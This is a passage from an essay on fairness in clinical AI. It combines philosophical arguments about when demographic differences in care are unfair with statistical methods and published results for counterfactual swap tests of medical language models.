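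These answers differ partly over what counts as proof. Requiring a causal explanation would exclude many useful predictors, but requiring only better predictions in past records could let in an attribute that just reflects unequal care. A sensible middle course is to require that the attribute improve predictions of something doctors' biases have not distorted, such as directly measured GFR, in patients like those the system will serve. The multiplier passed that test in the American data but failed it for Black patients in Britain.

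The strength of the evidence should also depend on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the attribute is relevant, L the harm of ignoring it if it is, and M the harm of using it if it isn't. Using the attribute does less expected harm when

q × L > (1 − q) × M

If L is nine times M, the attribute is worth using once q exceeds 10%, but if M is nine times L, q has to exceed 90%. An unnecessary gene test before carbamazepine means a small expense and a blood sample, while an undetected carrier may die, so fairly weak evidence about ancestry is enough to justify the test. Giving a patient less pain relief because of race could leave them in severe pain, so only very strong evidence would justify it.

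This favors a rule that puts the heaviest burden of proof on anyone who wants a system to give some patients less care. FairMedAgent's one-way exemption for patients who speak little English follows the same logic. But more care is not always better, since a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and a false alarm can lead to needless surgery. The rule also fails when care is scarce. A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, so any formula a hospital uses to set priorities will give some patients less.

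## Why an unjustified change is unfair

Suppose a system offers a coronary scan to the richer of the two 55-year-olds with chest pain and only reassurance to the poorer one, and everyone agrees that it had no medical reason to treat them differently. A skeptic can still call the missed scan an ordinary error. The argument that it is also unfair has five premises.

1. Patients have claims to medical care, and the strength of a claim depends on medical need.
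2. Two patients who are alike in every medically relevant fact have equal claims.
3. A system that changes its answer because of a demographic attribute treats two such patients differently.
4. If the effect is unjustified, nothing about the patients' needs supports the difference.
5. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally.

Therefore, the system treats one of the patients unfairly, even if nobody intended it. A swap test can provide the evidence for premise 3, and premise 4 follows from the definition of an unjustified effect. The other three premises depend on a theory of what people owe each other, and the philosopher John Broome developed the one that fits them best.

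### What a hospital owes its patients

For Broome, a person has a claim to something when someone owes it to them. Needing it is not always enough. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. She might have a claim on a neighbor she has helped in the past, but on hardly anyone else. A sick person, however, has a claim to see a doctor. Some reasons to treat a patient are not claims. If a hospital earns more by scanning the richer patient, that gives it a reason to scan him, but it doesn't mean the hospital owes him the scan.

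Someone who thinks of medical care as a product like any other will reject premise 1. That view is plausible for cosmetic surgery, which clinics sell to whoever can pay, but much less plausible for chest pain in an emergency department. A patient's insurance may affect what the hospital can bill, but not which test would best show whether he is having a heart attack.

People who accept premise 1 still disagree about how to measure need. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis And Fairness* describes the view that when doctors can't help everyone, each patient should get a chance of care in proportion to need, regardless of cost-effectiveness. Others would also consider how much each patient stands to gain. Piller shows that whether age matters depends on what people have a claim to. If they have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim than an old one to a scarce treatment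 that could save either. The two patients have equal claims if people are owed only medical attention.

Premise 2 doesn't depend on which view is right. The two chest-pain patients are equally ill and can expect the same benefit from a scan, so they have equal claims to one on either view.

### Equal claims and ordinary errors

Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. He treats fairness as a comparison between people, separate from the duty to satisfy their claims. The poorer patient therefore has two complaints. He needed a scan and didn't get one, and someone with the same need did. If the system had reassured both patients, each would have had only the first complaint. The skeptic who calls the missed scan an ordinary error overlooks the second complaint.

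On this theory, the hospital could restore fairness by canceling the richer patient's scan. Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair, but he thinks it would usually be wrong, because the hospital also has a duty to satisfy claims. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects that fairness itself should require satisfying claims. The disagreement makes little practical difference here, since on both views the hospital should scan the poorer patient.

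The comparison also shows which patient was treated unfairly. If neither patient needed the scan, it was the richer one, who received a needless dose of radiation while the poorer one received good advice. Patients have a claim to correct care, which may mean less care. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly count an accurate prediction as a good that people can have a fair chance of receiving.

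Broome compares actual people, so his account has trouble with a clinic that sees only poor patients. If the clinic's system reassures them all instead of offering scans because they are poor, there are no richer patients there to compare them with. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, solves this by comparing each person with an imagined counterpart. He describes a hospital lottery for a kidney in which the winner turns out to have friends on the staff. To show that the lottery wasn't rigged, the hospital would have to show that the losers would still have lost if they had been the ones with friends there. The clinic's system fails this kind of test, because its patients would have been offered scans if they had been richer. Castro allows that race or sex might sometimes ground a claim, so he doesn't rule out every response to them.

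Castro also distinguishes this unfairness from bad luck. He imagines a law school that could admit students by their exam scores or by their parents' education, with equal accuracy. A good applicant who does badly in the exam could easily have done better on another day, but an equally good applicant whose parents left school early would be rejected on almost any day. Similarly, a loose electrode can spoil anyone's electrocardiogram and mislead the system, but an error that depends on income will affect the poorer patient at every visit.

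An unjustified change is unfair even if nobody intended it, although some definitions of discrimination require intent. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination* starts from a simple definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait. "Because of" can mean that the trait was among the decision-maker's reasons or that it caused the disadvantage. The usual test for causation is whether the person would have avoided the disadvantage without the trait. A swap test applies this causal interpretation to software.

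The test can miss a cause when there are two. Suppose a record mentions both Medicaid and a night shelter, and either would be enough to make the system send the patient home. Changing only the insurer or deleting only the shelter would leave the answer the same. A tester has to change both to find the effect.

### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and most of their theories do not condemn every unjustified change.

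According to the theory closest to the fairness standard, people discriminate whenever they disadvantage someone for any trait, even a star sign, that is irrelevant to their goal. Sangiuliano gives two kinds of counterexample. An employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin relies on something irrelevant but doesn't discriminate. A restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of one race because racist customers would leave is discriminating, even though race is relevant to his profits. The standard for clinical AI avoids the second problem because it defines relevance by the patient's care, regardless of the hospital's other goals.

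In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) also requires equal treatment for people who equally meet the relevant criteria, but he distinguishes unfairness from discrimination. He considers it unfair to a qualified woman if one biased employer rejects her, but she can find work elsewhere. It becomes discrimination when many employers do the same and the disadvantages accumulate.

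Other theories hold that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Benjamin Eidelson argues that a person who discriminates fails to give someone else's interests their proper weight when deciding what to do. Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone. Whether an act is demeaning depends on its social meaning, which comes partly from how people have treated the group in the past. The person who commits the act must also have power over the other, but need not intend an insult.

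Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. He gives more weight to harm to people who are already badly off, and he also counts the combined effect of many small acts. Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can wrong people in several distinct ways, all of which fail to treat someone as an equal. It can keep a social group in a lower position. It can force people to treat a trait such as their race as a drawback whenever they make a decision. It can also deny someone a basic good, which is something a person needs to take part in society as an equal.

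In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) proposes the narrower view that discrimination is wrong in itself only if it comes from unwarranted hostility or from prejudice, by which he means beliefs formed in a culpably careless way.

The table applies these theories to three patients who need a scan and don't get one. The system refuses the first because he is poor, the second because he is rich and the third because he was born in March.

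| Theory | Poor patient | Rich patient | Patient born in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal claims (Broome) | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Irrelevant trait | Discrimination | Discrimination | Discrimination |
| Demeaning message (Hellman) | Wrong if the refusal demeans him | Probably not wrong | Not wrong |
| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Wrong | Less serious, or not wrongful discrimination | Probably not discrimination |
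| Several wrongs (Moreau) | Wrong | Wrong if it denies him a basic good | Wrong if it denies him a basic good |
| Disrespect (Eidelson) | Wrong if someone gave his interests too little weight | Same condition | Same condition |
| Hostility or prejudice (Arneson) | Wrong if hostility or prejudice caused it | Same condition | Same condition |

Only the first two theories apply to all three patients without a further condition. The table also shows that someone can call all three refusals unfair without calling them all discrimination. The claim that any unjustified change is unfair therefore depends mainly on the argument from equal claims, and most objections to the claim concern the word "any".

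### Arbitrary mistakes

Arneson describes a doughnut shop owner who announces that he will hire on a whim, and then does. This may be foolish, but the best applicant had no right to the job, so the owner has not wronged her. Some philosophers make a similar argument about software for hiring and lending. If a lender's algorithm turns away good borrowers because of a meaningless pattern in its training data, the lender loses money. The borrowers have no complaint about that alone, because the lender has no duty to them to pursue its profits efficiently.

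On this view, a mistake becomes a moral problem when it happens everywhere. Many lenders may buy the same product, or different products trained on the same data. A borrower whom the algorithm misjudges then can't get a loan from anyone. It is wrong to exclude the same person again and again, and it is worse when the rule is arbitrary, because nothing can justify the exclusion.

Unlike a doughnut shop or a bank, a hospital owes people care, so a hospital whose system refuses a scan to patients born in March fails to give them something it owes them. This is consistent with the argument about lending, under which an arbitrary refusal by one bank is a mistake but wrongs nobody, unless the person has some other right that makes it wrong. Whether other hospitals repeat the mistake also matters less when a single mistake can be fatal. A rejected borrower can try another bank, while a patient sent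 home with a heart attack may die before anyone else examines him.

Repeating the same error across hospitals can still make the unfairness worse, and medicine is prone to this. By 2020, developers of clinical deep-learning systems had drawn their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York, so systems from different companies could make the same errors. Suppose ten patients need a scan and two equally accurate models each miss a different one. If every hospital uses the first model, they all miss the same patient. The philosophers who worry about lending would choose between the models at random for each decision, so that each of the two patients is missed half the time. A hospital can do better by running both models and having a doctor review any patient whom either one flags. That would find all ten, although it would probably also produce more false alarms.

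### Two acceptable answers

Two painkillers may be equally effective for a broken wrist, with similar side effects and prices. If a system recommends one to white patients and the other to Black patients, race has changed the answer without a medical reason. But both groups receive what they have a claim to, so neither has a complaint under premise 5. The word "any" is too strong for this case. The pattern is still worth investigating, because its cause may also affect decisions where the options are not equally good.

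Acceptable options often differ in quality. Suppose doctors miss a heart attack in 50 of every 10,000 patients with this kind of chest pain who go home at once, and in 20 of every 10,000 who stay for a second troponin test. A hospital might accept either risk. But if its system always sends poorer patients home and keeps equally ill richer ones for the test, doctors will miss 30 more heart attacks per 10,000 poorer patients than per 10,000 richer ones. A doctor who reviewed the system's answers one at a time would approve them all, and would find the unfairness only by comparing the two groups.

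Sometimes the better option depends on what the patient wants. One person with a slow-growing cancer may prefer surgery, and another may prefer regular checks. If a system mentions both options to men of one ethnic group and only surgery to men of another, the second group loses a choice they should have had. This is wrong even if the two options lead to equally good health on average, and Moreau's idea that people should be free to make decisions without a trait being a disadvantage to them helps explain why.

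If the hospital has one scan slot left and both chest-pain patients have an equal claim to it, one of them has to wait. Jølstad (2023) discusses lotteries as a way to preserve fairness when patients tie on the main criteria for setting health priorities. Broome also defends lotteries because they give people equal chances, but he considers them second best because one person still goes without the good. A system that always gave the slot to the richer patient would not even give the two patients equal chances.

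### Changes that help a disadvantaged patient

Some audits have found changes that favor Black patients. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient are equally ill and both need a scan, but a system recommends it only for the Black patient. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it deepens inequality may not object to this difference, or may even welcome it.

The argument from equal claims applies to both patients. The white patient needed the scan as much as the Black patient did, and his group's advantages elsewhere do not help his heart. The hospital should correct the system by giving him the scan, since taking it away from the Black patient would help nobody. This is consistent with Lippert-Rasmussen's view that the same mistake is usually more serious when it falls on people who are already badly off. A hospital with time to fix only one of two such errors could reasonably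 choose the one that harms poorer patients.

Some differences that help a disadvantaged group have a reason. For example, the extra waiting time credited to Black kidney candidates corrects a known distortion, so it doesn't belong with differences that nobody can explain. A government might also decide openly to give poorer people priority to reduce inequality. Whether it should is a political question, and an accidental pattern in a language model is a poor way to settle it.

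Favorable stereotypes can also be unfair. Arneson mentions white abolitionists who held fanciful beliefs about the nobility of enslaved people, and argues that treating people differently because of such beliefs is wrongful discrimination if the beliefs were carelessly formed. If a clinical AI's answers reflected a stereotype that members of some group bear pain bravely, they might praise those patients but recommend too little medication.

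### Software has no attitudes

A language model can treat patients unfairly even though it doesn't despise anyone. If discrimination is wrong because it shows disrespect, software may seem unable to commit that wrong, but the argument from equal claims doesn't depend on disrespect. Similarly, if a machine that draws lottery tickets has a fault that keeps some people's tickets from coming up, the lottery is unfair to them, although the machine has no opinion of them.

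The organizations that build and use the system can also be disrespectful. Eidelson thinks that respecting people includes trying to find out what their interests are. A hospital that learns that its system underserves poor patients and keeps using it unchanged has given those patients' interests too little weight. A developer may be at fault even earlier, if it trains the system on old records without checking the system for bias. Arneson considers people culpable when they lazily absorb negative beliefs about an ethnic group from their culture, even if they feel no hostility toward the group. He also thinks that people should take more care over their beliefs when more is at stake, for example when allocating scarce lifesaving treatment rather than handing out good-conduct badges to Cub Scouts. Such a developer is careless in a similar way, and the stakes in medicine are high.

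The objection does show that premise 3 is too simple. Hinsch argues that an algorithm is neither fair nor unfair in itself and that we can judge it only as part of a social practice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, likewise argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best unclearly related to what happens to people. If a doctor orders the scan for both patients whatever the system recommends, the hospital has treated them alike. The changed answer is then a risk of unfair treatment. The size of this risk depends on how often doctors follow the system's advice. It is probably greater when a patient consults a chatbot at home with no doctor to correct it.

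### Random changes

A language model may offer the scan to one patient and not the other simply because its answers vary between runs. If, over many runs, it offers each patient the scan 70% of the time, income has no effect on the answer, so the difference is not an unjustified effect of a demographic attribute. Sangiuliano's example of the employer who tosses a coin suggests that it isn't discrimination either.

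The patient who misses out may still object. A lottery is a reasonable way to allocate something scarce, but if the hospital could have scanned everyone who needed a scan, it had no reason to leave anyone's to chance. Out of every hundred patients like these, thirty would go without a scan they needed. On Broome's theory, some unfairness also remains between those who get the scan and those who don't, because equal chances make up for only part of the difference in outcome. A hospital should therefore worry about random variation, but as a failure that can affect any patient.

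Decisions that look random across a group can be consistent for each patient. Imagine a test with 1,000 pairs of records that differ only in the patient's race. In 50 pairs, the AI refuses the Black patient a scan he needs and gives it to the white patient, on every run. In another 50, it does the reverse, also on every run. The two groups receive the same number of scans, so their overall rates show no bias. But 100 patients, half of them Black and half white, are refused a scan they need because of their race. Castro warns that a group's error rate doesn't show what chance each member had, and these 100 patients had no chance of a scan even though the groups' rates were equal.

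### A stereotype in the explanation

An answer can stay the same while the reasons for it change. Suppose the system recommends a second troponin test for both the Black patient and the white patient, but adds for the Black patient that people of his race tend to exaggerate their pain. Both receive the right test, so the argument about equal claims to treatment does not show that either answer is unfair.

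Hellman's theory gives a direct reason to object, because a hospital has power over its patients and the remark is demeaning. Andrea Sangiovanni describes a related harm, where a person loses the chance to have others recognize his identity as valuable. Critics reply that a demeaning message matters only if it hurts someone or comes from a bad attitude. They compare it to a slur used by a tourist who doesn't know what the word means.

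In a hospital, even these critics have reason to care about the explanation. The patient may read it and be hurt, or stop telling his doctors when he is in pain. If the system writes the remark into his record, the next doctor may give him too little pain relief. Giving a false explanation is also wrong in itself, because patients have a claim to accurate information about their own condition. A test that compared only the recommendations would miss that wrong.

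### The claim that survives

A hospital or company treats a patient unfairly if its system gives him worse care, or a worse chance of good care, because of a medically irrelevant demographic attribute. "Worse" means further from what the patient needs, which can include too much treatment. This is the strongest version of the claim that survives two objections. The original version was that any change without a medical reason is unfair, but a change between equally good answers is not unfair, and random variation is a different fault. The narrower claim applies to rich and poor patients alike, and it requires neither a bad motive nor a pattern beyond one hospital.

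Showing this kind of unfairness requires evidence that the answer changed and a judgment about which answer was better for the patient, and by how much. If the system recommends a scan for one 55-year-old and a repeat troponin test for the other, a cardiologist might consider the two plans equally safe. If it sends the second patient home without further tests or treatment, he has grounds for complaint.

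## Measuring a change in output

Suppose a system keeps a white patient with chest pain for a second troponin test but sends home a Black patient whose record is otherwise identical. Race may not be the reason, because the system might have sent the white patient home too if the tester had submitted his record a second time. The difference might also have disappeared or reversed if the tester had indicated race with a name instead of a label. Some scholars doubt that anyone can change a patient's race while keeping everything else the same.

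### Answers that change on their own

The instability floor measures how much a system's answers vary by chance. It is the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt in which the output changes. Testers need it to interpret the flip rate, which is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the output changes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor for a clinical agent, a system in which a language model takes a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. For each of 16 invented cases, the agent judged its urgency, ordered tests, read the results, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed pain relief and wrote up the case. The researchers ran each case ten times with the same patient description and compared every pair of runs. Across six yes-or-no actions, the runs differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

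| Action | Instability floor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the patient to intensive care | 2.2% | 0% to 6.7% |
| Prescribing any opioid | 2.5% | 0% to 6.2% |
| Referring the patient | 7.5% | 0% to 16.7% |
| Rating the case as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0% to 17.1% |
| Admitting the patient | 14.2% | 5.1% to 24.2% |
| Advising caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 6.4% to 29.6% |

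The last action may have the highest floor because the agent received no criteria for it, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. The agent made the same decision in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action.

The floor measured on one model is a poor estimate of the floor on another. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range.

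An early trial on four cases shows how easily noise can look like bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 actions, but resubmitting the original description changed 5. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not rely on either number because they had accidentally worded one prompt differently in the original version. Still, a tester who had only the first number would probably have reported a disparity.

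Testers can lower the floor by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with four models on their own computer, three always gave the same answer to a repeated question and the fourth almost always did. Repeated answers from a model on a company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons, probably because a server's calculations can vary slightly with the other requests it is handling.

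A test at temperature zero can also be misleading if the hospital uses a different setting. Suppose that at the hospital's setting, a system orders a scan for 95% of white patients and 60% of Black patients with the same record. At temperature zero, it would probably order the scan for everyone, because that is the likelier choice for both groups, and the test would miss the 35-point gap. If the rates at the hospital's setting were 51% and 49%, the same test could show the system ordering a scan for every white patient and no Black patients.

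### How a real effect changes the flip rate

The flip rate is a surprisingly weak measure of bias. Let p be the probability that a system orders a scan for one patient in a pair, and q the probability for the other. The answers differ if the system orders the scan for the first patient only or for the second only, so

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Running the first patient's record twice gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the floor for that record. The floor for the second record is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so

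flip rate = average floor + (p − q)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this formula for any yes-or-no action whose runs are independent. Suppose the system orders the scan for the first patient with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.6. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. A difference of 10 percentage points in how often the system orders the scan therefore raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average floor.

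If all these patients needed the scan, the first group would have ten more missed scans per hundred patients than the second, yet the flip rate would look like noise. A flip rate close to the noise floor therefore doesn't prove that the answers are fair.

The comparison is even less informative if the tester measures only one of the two floors. In this example, the first patient's floor and the flip rate are both 50%, so there seems to be no effect. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the first patient's floor is 48% and the flip rate is 44%. The system would seem more consistent between the two patients than with the first patient alone, despite the 20-point gap between their probabilities.

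### Counting who gains and who loses

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If the first patient has a 0.5 probability of getting the scan and the second has a 0.6 probability, a tester who ran 100 pairs would expect 20 in which only the first patient got it and 30 in which only the second did. The difference, 10 in 100, equals the gap between the two probabilities, not the square of that gap.

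McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, ignores the pairs in which both patients got the same answer. If the attribute has no effect, each remaining pair is equally likely to favor either patient, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses of a fair coin split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about a fifth of the time, so that result from 100 pairs would not be enough to show an effect. With 1,000 pairs at the same rates, the expected split would be 300 to 200, which a fair coin almost never produces.

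Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated how often this test would detect a 10-point shift in the same direction in every case, with one run per patient. The test detected the shift in under 1% of simulations with 16 cases, 44% with 100 cases and 94% with 300. If a test with few cases finds no bias, it may therefore have had almost no chance of detecting any.

The test also misses effects that cancel out across cases. When the simulated shift favored one group in half the cases and the other group in the rest, the test detected it only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases, although the flip rate was nearly the same as before. To find these effects, a tester has to run both versions of each case many times and compare the results case by case.

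### Labels, names, pronouns, dialect and life stories

Once a tester has shown that the output changes with the wording, they still need to find out which part of the wording caused the change, because every way of indicating a patient's group also conveys other information.

| Cue | Example | What else may affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "a Black man" | The label draws attention to race, and developers may have trained the model to respond carefully to it |
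| Name | Tyrone or Todd | The name may suggest social class, age or religion, or the model may not link it to a group |
| Pronoun | "she" for "he" | Other details in the record may point to the original sex |
| Dialect | "I been having tremors for a week" | Grammar, vocabulary and reading level change too |
| Life story | A paragraph about losing a job and a home | The record gets longer and may gain medically relevant facts |

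An explicit label changes the least text, but it doesn't always make a model show less bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on word associations with Standard Dutch and Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that several ethnic groups share. The models tended to match Straattaal words with names typical of people with a migration background. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups explicitly made this bias stronger, especially in larger models. Matching words with names is very different from giving medical advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that labels always hide bias.

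Names are more natural in a medical record but less precise. A list of typically white names that researchers often use includes Shlomo and Seamus, which also suggest a religion or a nationality. With only one name per group, a tester can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the group, so Young and Matthews used two names per group in their pain cases.

Swapping pronouns is simple when the complaint is a sprained ankle. But if the record also mentions a prostate examination, changing "he" to "she" creates a contradiction, and the model may respond to that instead of the change in gender. Life stories, like the backgrounds in FairMedQA, are a problem when they add a believable reason for different care.

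### One group, different conclusions

The choice of cue would matter less if every cue for a group had the same effect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries or the law. In the health prompts, users described symptoms and asked whether they should get medical care, and the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or sex.

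They indicated that a user was Black or white, and male or female, using a label, a first name, or an earlier chatbot conversation with a real person from that group. They also translated the prompts into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, as a further cue for race. A native speaker checked all 546 translated phrases and corrected two. The models were GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

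The cue often affected answers more than the group did. The researchers measured how each cue changed a model's answers to each prompt, then correlated the changes. The correlation was about 0.98 when they used the same cue for Black and white users, but about 0.66 when they used different cues for users of the same race. In repeated runs on a smaller set of health prompts, the share of yes answers from GPT-5.2 ranged from 72% to 92%, depending on the cue. Random variation was far too small to explain that range.

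Tonneau and colleagues then compared Black and white users separately for each of the nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, at least one cue produced a statistically clear difference favoring one race, while another cue produced one favoring the other race. The same was true of men and women. For race, the conclusion from a single cue differed from the most common conclusion for that model and topic 32.4% of the time.

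Most of these differences were small. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 advised Black users to get care between 0.7% less often and 7.7% more often than white users. A reversal between small differences is less worrying than one between large ones, but a tester who used only one cue could easily have blamed the model for the wrong bias. The models had to answer with one word or one number, so the experiment does not show how their explanations would have differed.

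One possible reason for the inconsistency is that models don't recognize every cue. When the researchers asked each model to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users labeled Black as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. It guessed Black for 10% of the prompts in dialect and under 1% of those with an earlier conversation. These guesses are only a rough guide to what affects a model's advice, but they suggest that a test using names can find no bias simply because the model did not infer the user's race from the name.

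A cue can also change a model's advice without the model identifying the group. OLMo never identified users writing in African American Vernacular English as Black, yet it suggested salaries about 8% lower for them than for users writing in standard English and recommended medical care about 8% more often. The grammar and vocabulary alone may have caused this, rather than an inference about race. But the symptoms were the same, so the difference in medical advice had no medical reason, and it would mostly affect Black patients.

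Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users produce and reporting each result separately. For a system that reads hospital notes, those cues would include labels and names, while for a chatbot used at home they would include dialect and earlier conversations. An average across cues could hide a serious problem with one of them.

Testers can also check whether any edit of the same kind would have changed the answer. FairMedAgent includes one version of each case that adds the patient's eye color and another that adds an invented nationality. If eye color changes the answer as much as race does, the model is probably reacting to the edit itself rather than to race. The form of the question can also affect the answer. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the choice between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about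 as large as the demographic ones.

### Whether race and sex can be swapped

A tester may allow for random variation, use several cues and still find a consistent difference. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, would object to describing that difference as the effect of race on two otherwise identical patients. Her title refers to a 1984 sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat him as a white man. A swap test relies on much the same idea.

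In her view, this idea treats race as only skin color, a name or some other sign that can change while the person stays the same. She argues that racial categories come from a history that includes slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and work. Because of that history, race affects what a person's other characteristics mean. She concludes that nobody can identify discrimination just by finding that race caused an outcome, without a theory of what race is and what fair treatment would be.

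Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a similar objection about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* An analyst who uses a causal diagram, like the one for CT scans, assumes that one arrow can be changed without affecting the others. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. On this view, the habit of blaming women's pain on anxiety is not a separate effect of sex that could disappear while everything else about being a woman stayed the same.

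The objection applies even when two files match word for word. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine a prosecutor who reads that two people, one Black and one white, have never been arrested. Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest, so the prosecutor may find the clean record more surprising for the Black person. Matching the two people on arrests therefore makes them differ in another way. Similarly, four cardiology visits can indicate a sicker heart in a Black patient than in a white patient if doctors refer Black patients less readily.

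The researcher therefore has to choose which similarities call for equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a moral choice as well as a technical one. They want researchers to state and defend the assumptions behind experiments on discrimination, but they don't reject such experiments or the conclusions of many existing ones.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that these experiments don't need to change anyone's race. They change a signal of race, such as the name on a job application, to what it would probably have been if the applicant were from another group. He compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for an authentic painting. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see how much buyers offer. Authenticity is valuable only because people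 value it, but it is still different from the label.

Weinberger also returns to Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. She points out that an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would misunderstand that society. Weinberger agrees that giving a commoner a cape would not explain why Royals have privileges, but he thinks it would be a good way to find out whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently.

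This reply is convincing for clinical AI, because the system never meets the patient and receives only signals. If it gives worse advice when a record says "Black" instead of "white", it is responding to that word, whatever the right theory of race may be. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also want researchers to defend their choice of which similarities count, and the fairness standard counts only medically relevant ones. Their objection still limits what a good result can show, since earlier discrimination may have affected the rest of a patient's record.

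Weinberger's reply also depends on the signal being recognizable. Before a well-known experiment with job applications, the researchers surveyed people about names and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not see them as distinctively Black. Testers of clinical AI should run a similar check on the model, since it may not associate a name with a race even when people do.

A tester also has to decide what else to change along with the signal. Suppose a man's record says that his husband brought him to the hospital. If the tester changes only the patient's sex, the marriage is no longer same-sex, so any change in the answer could be due to either difference. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well keeps the marriage same-sex. Weinberger discusses the same ambiguity in a lawsuit about a man fired for being married to a man, where the two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about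 sex discrimination. For a medical record, the tester can run all four combinations of patient and spouse to see which details change the answer.

### What a sound test reports

A report on a swap test should include:

- the model, its version and settings, and the date, because companies can update a model without changing its name
- the reason why the attribute is medically irrelevant in each case, written down before the test
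- the exact wording of both versions, with every detail that changed
- the number of cases, the number of runs per case and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect
- the instability floor for each action, measured on both versions
- the number of changes in favor of each group, as well as the flip rate
- separate results for each cue, and for a harmless edit such as eye color
- which answer was better for the patient, and by how much

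## What swap tests of language models have found

Few published swap tests of clinical language models report everything on that list, which is one reason their results seem to conflict. In a test published in 2025, patients' housing, income and sexuality affected the advice of all nine models. A later test with tighter controls found no reliable effect of race or sex on pain treatment.

In 2023, before either test, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial language models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, five times each. As Young and Matthews recount, every model repeated some debunked claims, and the answers varied between repeats. Xiao and colleagues add that Claude used race-based formulas for Black patients' kidney function and lung capacity. American kidney specialists had dropped race from their formula only two years earlier, so much of the models' training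 text probably still included it. Such errors are easy to miss when answers vary. If a model repeats a false claim in one run out of five, someone who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing it.

### A thousand emergency patients in 32 versions

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

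The method is clearest in an earlier round with 500 cases and 432,000 answers, described in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case had 24 versions. One gave no demographic details except age, and the other 23 each added a label such as "Black", "unhoused", "transgender woman" or "high-income". The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5, all from 2024. They had to say whether the case was urgent, how much testing the patient needed, where to treat the patient and whether to order a mental health assessment.

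The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. The percentages in this table are changes in the average score compared with the version with no label.

| Question | Models with significant differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | All nine | Homeless patients, GPT-4o: +73.3% |
| Where to treat the patient | Seven | Homeless patients, Phi-3.5-mini: +13.6% |
| Further testing | Four | High-income patients, Qwen-2-72B: +7.4% |
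| Urgency | Two | Homeless patients, Gemma 2 9B: +3.0% |

According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, the patterns in the published version appeared in all nine models and survived correction for the large number of comparisons.

Omar and colleagues did not measure an instability floor in the earlier round. This matters less than it would for a flip rate, because they compared averages over hundreds of cases, where random changes in both directions mostly cancel out. A more serious problem is that the comparison patient had no label, so some of the difference between a "Black" patient and an unlabeled one may come from adding a label of any kind. Comparing high-income with low-income patients avoids this problem, since both are labeled.

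### Which differences had a medical reason

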